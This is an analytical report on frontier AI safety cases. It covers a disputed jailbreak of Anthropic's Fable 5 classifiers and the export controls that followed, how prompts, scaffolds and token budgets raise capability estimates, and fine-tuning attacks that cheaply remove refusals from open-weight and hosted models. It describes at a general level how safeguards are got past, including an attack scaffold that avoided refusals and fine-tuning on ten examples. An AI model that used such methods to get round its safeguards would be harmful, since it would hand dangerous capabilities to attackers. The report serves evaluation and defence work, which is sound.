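Anthropic's other argument is that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that they still catch a harmful request that looks somewhat more innocent than it is. Anthropic calls these harmless but blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for apparent danger, and harmful requests score at least 70. A developer that blocks everything from 40 upwards will annoy people whose harmless requests score 50, but it gains a margin against tricks that lower scores. If a trick takes 15 points off every score, requests that used to score between 40 and 55 will get through, but a harmful request that used to score 70 will score 55 and still be blocked. Harmful requests will get through only if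 a trick takes off more than 30 points.

Anthropic classes Amazon's technique as a minor jailbreak, meaning one that gets only into the safety margin. It treats jailbreaks that unlock one specific harmful behaviour as more serious, and universal ones as the most serious. On this view, the classifier made a mistake but the safety case still held, because the case depended on the safeguards keeping users away from the dangerous capabilities, not on the classifier catching every request it was set to catch.

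That reasoning is sound if the trick affects all requests about equally. Real jailbreaks may not, and a disguise might lower one request's score by 15 points and another's by 40. Harmless material getting through is therefore a reason to investigate further. Testers can't know that the margin held until they have tried the technique on increasingly harmful requests and found where it stops working.

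The edge of the margin also moves as other models improve. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of the cyber work that its classifiers should and shouldn't block. On that list, finding flaws counts as low-risk if other models or tools can already find them, and high-risk if other widely available models can't. Anthropic's margin covers much of the low-risk category. A serious jailbreak could therefore become a minor one when a rival releases a new model, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed.

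Publishing this list at launch would have helped Anthropic. The company did warn users then that the safeguards would catch harmless requests, but outsiders can't tell from a list published after a dispute whether the developer set its criteria before it knew how they would apply to the finding.

### The repair and its cost

Anthropic fixed the bypass even though it considered the problem minor. Working with the government, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

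By Anthropic's own reasoning, the repair did little to improve safety. The company had called the behaviour routine defensive work, and blocking it made the model less useful for routine work. The repair makes more sense as a step needed to end the suspension, or as a precaution in case the technique reached further than the tests had shown. Its value as a precaution is hard to judge, because the 99% figure covers the technique in Amazon's report and not the variants an attacker would try next.

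The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined both the safeguards Fable 5 had at launch and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". Their opinion carries some weight because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. But the opinion is second-hand, and safeguards can be very strong in general and still have one serious weakness.

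Anthropic kept adjusting the trade-off. Opus 5, which followed in July, has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Anthropic lets all Opus 5 users search source code for flaws. The company could allow this partly because Opus 5 is far worse than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks. Anthropic widened the safety margin again for the more capable Fable 5.1, although false positives were still less common than at Fable 5's launch, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

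### The government's case and its critics

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos, and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes him saying the administration acted "reluctantly".

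A senior official accuses Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In the same article, a source close to the company denies that Anthropic ever refused to make a repair and says the first call included no details it could act on.

The officials had better reasons than their critics tended to acknowledge. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from a false alarm. Anthropic had repeatedly called Mythos-level hacking skills too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards kept those skills from the public. Since the NSA said the safeguards could be removed, an official might reasonably want the model taken offline before the analysis was done. This is a good argument for a pause of a few days, but a weaker one for an open-ended order that came with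 no specific evidence.

Moussouris thought the officials had misread the report. She runs the security company Luta Security, co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that Amazon had observed something defenders need AI models to do, and that any attempt to stop it would only make the model worse for defence. Anthropic's extra false positives support her claim that a fix would make the model worse, although the 99% figure suggests that a fix was more feasible than she expected.

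Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were very good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris acknowledged that colleagues who shared her view hadn't yet read Amazon's report. The letter is useful evidence about what rival models can do, but provides little evidence about what Amazon found.

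Anthropic was also judging its own safeguards. It chose which models to compare, ran the comparison and decided where the safety margin ended. It had confidential plans to sell shares to the public, and Herrera and Nolan describe the controls as an existential threat to the company. It also picked Moussouris as a reviewer, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read the report. She had relevant expertise and her own reputation to protect. But according to Kahn, a source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", so her review was unlikely to settle the dispute. A reviewer whom both sides had accepted beforehand would have been more useful.

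The case is an imperfect guide to how governments will respond to the next jailbreak, because Anthropic's relations with the US government were already bad. Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over military uses of its models. The NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The same finding about another company's model might have led only to a phone call and an unpublicized fix.

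### Who knew what

By Herrera and Nolan's account, Amazon learned of the problem first, then Anthropic, then the government. Kahn found it unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. The important warning came from outside Anthropic, and none of these accounts attributes the discovery to the company's own monitoring. Anthropic had begun keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to investigate new jailbreaks, but three days was little time to find anything that way.

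The warning gave Anthropic very little time. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues allowed a month to correct a deployment. In this case, the government learned of the finding two days after launch and had the model offline a day later. Calculating how long a correction can safely take is of limited use to a developer when someone else can set the deadline. A developer needs to be able to reproduce a reported jailbreak and test rival models within hours, and to have someone available who can explain the results to officials.

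The government and Anthropic may have been discussing different evidence. On 12 June, Anthropic said that the government had given it only "verbal evidence", and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. It understood that officials had received one potential jailbreak. Fox Business, however, reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If one of those five had found something that wasn't in Amazon's report, Anthropic would have missed it in its reruns.

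There was also no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a developer has to withdraw a model. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no current model has. Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases across the industry. At launch it had promised to update its defences quickly if a public, universal jailbreak appeared, but Amazon's finding was unpublished and, by Anthropic's account, narrow. CNAS wants a permanent government process to reproduce each reported attack and test it on models across the industry. This would resemble the comparison Anthropic ran, but the developer would not be assessing its own model.

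When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the government. For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards. It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share any new safeguards for independent testing. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research. It will also help develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry. Separately, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with other companies and opened a reporting programme for outside researchers.

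*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out his own terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

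Most of these arrangements send information from Anthropic to the government. In June, the government had much of the information that Anthropic lacked. Officials had heard from at least six companies and the NSA, while Anthropic was trying to work out which report had caused the order. None of the four commitments requires officials to show a developer their evidence before they order its model offline.

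## How later elicitation and agent scaffolds change capability estimates

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 was about whether people could get past its safeguards. An inability argument can fail even if every safeguard works, if someone gets the model to complete a task it failed in the developer's tests. A better prompt, another tool, a longer run or a little more training may be enough.

A model's score on a sound test is a lower bound on what it can do, because a model that fails a task might succeed with a different prompt, better tools or more computation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that if a developer releases a model widely without serious elicitation, a later technique may reveal that its safeguards were insufficient. It also acknowledges that there will always be some way to raise the score further, and doesn't settle how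 much elicitation effort is enough.

### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad attempt to measure these gains. It reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training run, such as asking it to reason step by step, giving it a web browser, or generating 100 answers and having a second model pick the best.

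A five-point gain on a maths test and a five-point gain on a coding test may mean very different things. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked how much more computation a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computation used to train the original model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that performs as well without the technique as the original does with it.

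The gain from a new technique can be expressed as the increase in training computation that would raise the score by the same amount. For example, researchers raised a model's score on a maths test by 8 percentage points by training the second model that picks its answers to check every step of a solution and not just the result. On the same test, a model trained with 200 times as much computation scored 72%, 20 points more than the smaller model's 52%. If multiplying training computation by a given factor always adds the same number of points, the technique raised the score as much as training with about eight times the computation (200^(8/20)) would.

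Most of the estimates were above 5 and some were above 20. When a technique needed further training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run, although some techniques made the model 100 times more expensive to run. Many people who cannot afford to train a leading model can therefore improve one.

Davidson and colleagues admit that their individual estimates are rough. They ran no experiments of their own, and the method used in the example above gives an implausible gain of 1.2 million for one combination of techniques on a maths test. The measure also works badly for scaffolds. A bare model can't run code or browse the web, so no amount of extra training would let it match an agent at tasks that require either. Gains can also be limited to certain tasks. A model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a translation system gained more than 20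 on maths and factual questions, but nothing on translation.

A bigger weakness for a safety case is that the benchmarks measured ordinary skills. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to extend the estimates into a trend over time, but concluded that the data were insufficient and called for experiments on dangerous capabilities.

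METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran experiments to help developers choose a safety margin. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 varied tasks. OpenAI's further training had raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight actions at each step. The rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently as an agent. More recent results, especially in cybersecurity, are less reassuring.

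### The same model with more computation

The simplest way to improve a model's results is to let it work for longer. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model can read and write. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular set limits far higher than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. An average attempt at the 50 million limit cost around $10, and none cost more than $60.

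Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. A developer that tested only at 2 million tokens would find that the model nearly always fails, while anyone spending a few dollars per attempt could see it succeed almost a third of the time.

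*More compute, more capability* reports the effect as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation because the suite's longest task, according to AISI, takes a person 12 hours. Some of the newest models solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with the smaller budget, so the suite can't measure how much a better scaffold would improve them.

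Long tasks take more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. One of AISI's tests, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

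Outside cybersecurity, the evidence is mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five other benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold. They compared scores at the compute budgets typical of published evaluations with scores at much larger budgets.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
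|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the software benchmarks are small because evaluators already use large token budgets for them, so the published scores already include most of the gain from extra computation. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on software tasks when the budget goes from 1 million tokens to 10 million. An outsider's room to improve on a developer's score therefore depends heavily on how much computation the developer used.

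The gain also depends on whether the model gets a signal when it fails. In half the runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. An attacker trying to exploit a software flaw gets such feedback automatically, because the exploit either works or doesn't. Someone following a laboratory protocol may not find out for weeks whether it worked.

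*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a later paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that a model trained with a tenth of the computation can make up the difference by using about 25 times as much at run time. AISI's example, from 2 million tokens to 50 million, is also a 25-fold increase, so it would correspond to a compute-equivalent gain of about ten. This is only a rough guide, since MIRI also found that performance eventually levels off and that the trade-off varies between tasks.

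### The same model in a different scaffold

The evidence on scaffolds is more mixed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a basic loop in which the model acts and then looks at the result, another wrote a full plan before starting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points but GPT-5.5's by only 6.

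The 28-point gap excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault. Counting those as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The basic loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap. That is a flaw in a study of scaffolds, but it matters little to a developer worried about misuse, because attackers also choose their own tools. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this.

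In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR found that replacing its own general-purpose scaffolds with the specialised programming scaffolds sold by Anthropic and OpenAI had almost no effect. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's basic loop 50.7% of the time. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold only 14.5% of the time. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code to 32 million barely changed the result.

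METR's finding is good evidence that a polished commercial scaffold won't necessarily beat a competent simple one. It is weaker evidence about scaffolds built for attacking networks. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested one of these, ARTEMIS, which runs several agents in parallel under a supervisor. ARTEMIS significantly outperformed Codex, Claude Code and other existing scaffolds, including in some comparisons that used the same underlying models. The models also refused to do the work in some of the other scaffolds but never in ARTEMIS, and the study attributes this to the scaffold and its prompts. One piece of outside software both raised the models' capability and got past a safeguard, so a developer with separate teams for the two problems could easily underestimate it.

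Attackers can also improve an agent cheaply and without expertise. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) started with an open-weight model that solved 58% of a set of exercises from a high-school hacking competition. They limited themselves to eight hours of computation on one advanced chip, which cost less than $36, and used no outside help. The best method, which had the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure, raised the score by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%. Training the model on 33 of its own successful attempts also helped.

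The 58% baseline allowed one attempt per exercise, whereas the best methods allowed several. Wei and colleagues think allowing several attempts is realistic when an attacker has a copy of the target program and can start again at will. It is less realistic against a live network that locks accounts after a few wrong passwords.

Further training can give a weak model a large relative gain that still leaves it weak. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), further training raised a small model's success rate on a set of hacking exercises from 2.0% to 7.7%. That is nearly a fourfold improvement, but a developer should compare the 7.7% with the level at which the model becomes dangerous.

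### Setting a margin and a trigger

Davidson and colleagues also recommend a safety buffer. They cite an early Anthropic policy that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated the threshold as met once the model passed half of the tasks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests setting a limit halfway to a human expert's level. Neither rule is based on a forecast of how much elicitation will improve, and developers rarely publish such forecasts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 25% on this point, partly because the developer hadn't explained how it made sure its buffer was wide enough.

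The invented model M from the first section shows how a developer might do the calculation. M solved 9 of 40 practice break-ins, and a trained apprentice solves 20. The developer decides that M must stay below 20 for the next year, even with more skilled users.

Suppose M solves two more exercises each time its token budget doubles, and the developer expects token prices to fall by three-quarters within the year. The same money would then buy attackers two more doublings, which adds four exercises. For better prompts and scaffolds, the developer uses METR's 2024 figure of 8 percentage points, or about three exercises out of 40. The highest score it expects is 9 + 4 + 3 = 16, so the inability argument still holds, with some margin.

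If the developer uses Starace's 28 points instead, scaffolds alone add 11 exercises, the expected score is 24, and the argument fails before release. Starace's figure is the gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds, so if a developer has tried several and reported the best result, its score already includes part of that gain. But whether M needs strong safeguards still depends on which of two respectable studies is used, so the developer should say which figure it chose and why.

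Once the developer has settled on an allowance of seven exercises, it has a trigger.

| Best score anyone can get from M | What it means | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or less | Elicitation is improving within the forecast | Record the score and the margin that remains |
| 17 to 19 | The forecast was wrong, but M is still below the limit | Reassess M and set a new margin |
| 20 or more | M can no longer pass as unable to do the task | Restrict M unless its safeguards are sufficient without the inability argument |

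The public scaffold in the original example, which raised M from 9 exercises to 24, falls in the last row. The purpose of the margin is to produce results like the middle row, which warn the developer while the model is still acceptable.

The developer should compare each new best score with the original 9, not with the previous best. Two papers that each add four exercises are individually within the allowance of seven, but if their techniques work together, M gains eight and reaches 17. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined techniques gain less than their separate results suggest, but they had too little data to check, so the developer has to test the combination.

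M's starting score is uncertain too. With 40 exercises, 9 successes are compatible with a true level anywhere from about 4 to 14. Adding the allowance to 14 gives 21, which is over the limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises more testing whenever the range of uncertainty overlaps the threshold. Using four times as many exercises would roughly halve the range.

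Assessors have already made judgements of this kind, though less explicitly. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose certain risks, including the automation of AI research. It later judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk incremental step, estimating its time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. Because such estimates can be this uncertain, developers should be wary of setting very precise triggers for reviewing a safety case.

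### Whether a published gain matters

A gain on one kind of task may not carry over to another, even within the same field. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gave agents larger budgets for both attacking and defending computer systems. In attack exercises, the extra money usually led to longer exploration and more successes. In a defence exercise, where the agent had to investigate an intrusion, the money often went on more searches after the agent had already missed the crucial clue, and the results didn't meaningfully improve. This suggests that better elicitation may not help defenders as much as attackers.

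A higher score can also come from a change in the test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that changing only the format of the questions moved safety scores by 5 to 20 points. One model scored 90% on a test of bias, and 99% on the same questions without the multiple-choice options. Some scaffolds change the format before the model receives the question. If an outside team reports that its scaffold raised a score by ten points, the developer should check that the model received the same questions in the same format with and without the scaffold.

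Cyberattack exercises often leave out the defenders, alarms and locked accounts that make attacks on real networks harder. But ARTEMIS found and exploited technically complex flaws on a real network, though it reported more false positives than the human professionals did. A skilled user could probably weed these out, whereas a beginner might waste days on them, so the uplift from the same scaffold may vary considerably with the user's skill.

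Most published results concern another developer's model, usually an old one. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined thousands of papers that evaluate language models. In the median paper, the models were about 10 points behind the best available one on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the gap was growing by 4 points a year. Developers still shouldn't dismiss these findings. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones, so a technique that adds five points to last year's model could add more to this year's. Starace's results show that it could also add almost nothing, so the developer can't know the effect until it tries the technique on its own model.

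### Deciding what to retest

Computation is the smaller part of the cost of retesting every model in every new scaffold. AISI's set of short cyber tasks has 71 exercises. At around $10 an attempt, five attempts at each would cost about $3,550 for one model in one scaffold. Testing ten models in 20 scaffolds would cost about $710,000, which a leading developer could afford but a small one might not.

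Comparing commercial scaffolds fairly takes skilled labour, which is hard to find. METR had to modify the scaffolds, read through failed attempts, correct scores where stray spaces had made right answers count as wrong, and check for cheating. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its limited capacity means it measures some models late and skips others.

A small first test can show which scaffolds deserve that labour. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks and proposes using only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to show which agent is better. This filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and left the agents in almost the same order. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also found that small samples of tasks can preserve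 rankings, although Ndzomga warns that randomly chosen samples vary a lot.

With 40 exercises, the filter would leave between 12 and 22. If the new scaffold does no better on these than the developer's best existing one, the developer can probably stop there. If it does better, the developer should run the full set of exercises with a large token budget, because the trigger depends on M's absolute score, and Ndzomga found that small sets predict absolute scores poorly when the scaffold changes.

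The filter drops tasks that almost no agent has solved, but a dangerous new scaffold might stand out by solving them. For safety work, a developer should put a few of these tasks back, even though most scaffolds will fail them all. It should also be careful about using short runs to save money, because no short run would have shown a model completing The Last Ones. AISI is working on ways to forecast a model's performance at high budgets from cheaper tests, and the steady gain per doubling suggests that this may often work.

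A developer should use its models' safety cases to decide which to test first. A model that has nearly used up its margin should come first, especially if its safety case rests on inability and it has no strong safeguards. Testing is less urgent for a model behind good safeguards, but a better scaffold still raises the harm that a jailbreak could do, so the developer has to update that estimate as well. Open-weight models need early attention because the developer can't withdraw them. In Starace's study, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 gained more from a change of scaffold on the easier questions than any of the larger models did, so testing only the most capable model would cost less but could miss larger gains in other models.

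## Fine-tuning attacks and open-weight models

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, unlike better prompts and scaffolds. Each training step adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the model's answers closer to a set of chosen examples. Companies use fine-tuning to teach a model their house style or their industry's vocabulary.

Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model and runs it on its own servers. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on their own hardware, and the developer sees neither the data nor the resulting model.

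The safety case for the hypothetical model M assumes that customers use M only in the form that was tested. A fine-tuning service threatens that assumption, and if the developer publishes M's parameters, or weights, it can no longer rely on it. Publishing the weights also removes most of the protection from safeguards, because anyone who downloads M can run it without classifiers and train away its refusals. The developer then has to argue that M lacks dangerous capabilities, or that it adds little to what other open models already offer.

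### Ten examples for twenty cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a little retraining can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's paid service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that received the most harmful grade. The rates before fine-tuning vary because the tests used different system prompts.

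| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama 2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content (highest result) | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 72.1% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary training set | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly, an ordinary training set | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

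Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and training Llama 2 on them took five steps. As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, none of their attacks set off OpenAI's screening of customers' data. They told OpenAI about the results before publishing.

The last two rows pose a different problem for a safety case. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday instructions and answers that a business might use in good faith. A customer could weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning on them without noticing, and screening the data for harmful content would not help.

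The grades measured whether a model complied, not whether its answers would have helped anyone do serious damage. GPT-3.5 Turbo was probably too weak to give that kind of help. A developer in 2023 whose safety case relied on its model being unable to help could therefore have left the case unchanged after reading the paper, but one that relied on refusals would have needed to revise it.

### How fine-tuning services responded

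OpenAI already screened fine-tuning data when Qi and colleagues ran their tests, and better screening would have caught some of the attacks. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100 harmful examples, while OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 instructions. Neither flagged the ten examples with no openly harmful content. Mixing 100 examples of safe behaviour into the harmful data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23.0%, still more than ten times the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning.

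In February 2025, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Illusory Safety* that the strongest models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for fine-tuning (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were still vulnerable to fine-tuning attacks. FAR.AI had also found that larger, more capable models could be even more vulnerable to some of these attacks.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there can't start. Since 2 July, the same has applied to those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers won't be able to start new training either. OpenAI gave no reason, so this may have been a business decision.

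Whatever the motive, the closure reduces how much of the safety case new fine-tuning attacks can undermine, but customers can keep using the models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying model. A developer in this position therefore still has to check whether a new finding affects the fine-tuned copies it hosts. Because those copies run on its own servers, it can test them, put classifiers around them or switch them off.

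### OpenAI attacks its own model

None of that is possible after an open-weight release, so OpenAI tried to find out beforehand how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it published in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

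OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss heavily but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which rewards a model for successful answers. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web and answer specialist questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

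OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The comparison with o3 tested whether the retrained model was dangerous in absolute terms. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. A retrained gpt-oss that was weaker than o3 should also be below the threshold. The comparison with the open models tested how much risk the release would add, since a release adds little if people can already download something as good.

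In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Every model scored 0% on simulated network attacks unless it received hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

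Testing gpt-oss after hostile fine-tuning is much better than counting how often the released model refuses. The test was also cautious, because the rival open models didn't get the same hostile training and the comparison therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

### What could overturn the result

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons they may have underestimated their model, and OpenAI should watch for developments in each. Their scaffolds were simple, and better ones can raise scores considerably. Their training dataset was small and patchy, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker might also train the model further on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, to restore the missing knowledge.

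They also left open the possibility of combining gpt-oss with other models. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, a later test of hacking ability, found that DeepSeek v4 Pro didn't materially improve on existing open-weight models on its own, but did when combined with another one, GLM 5.1. Very few benchmarks test such pairs, so a developer could follow every published score for its model and still miss this kind of improvement.

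More attempts could also help attackers. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional hacking exercise to solve 75% of them. They thought needing so many tries would deter someone trying to attack a live system undetected, but could be feasible for a well-resourced group searching open-source code for flaws. Such a search costs less as computation gets cheaper.

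The cybersecurity conclusion had more room for error than the biology one. A model that scores 0% on simulated attacks is far from the High threshold, whereas a model that roughly equals o3 in biology doesn't have to improve much to surpass o3. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, so the High threshold in biology was not far off.

Progress in other open models has the opposite effect, because it shrinks the uplift from gpt-oss. But Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons alone. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test, models become dangerous at 60, and each new release beats the last by 3 points. Each developer can honestly say that its model adds little, yet the seventh release scores 61, which is above the danger threshold.

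### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Researchers have tried to build open-weight models that resist harmful fine-tuning, but most attempts fail when someone else tests them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences, and tried up to 40 settings for each attack. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model reached at least 0.74 under the most effective attack while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

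One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Other defences did well against a deliberately weakened attack but failed against the full one. These results fit a pattern described in an earlier review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite. According to the review, inventors often report that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best survive several hundred.

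These defences try to hide or suppress something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning it. They removed documents that contained terms associated with biological threats (between 8% and 9% of the total in the strictest version), then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences had withstood.

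The attack's 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend 10,000 times as much, although finding enough suitable text might be harder than paying for the computation. The models could also still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. An added defence reduced this problem, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

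Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on its biology scores.

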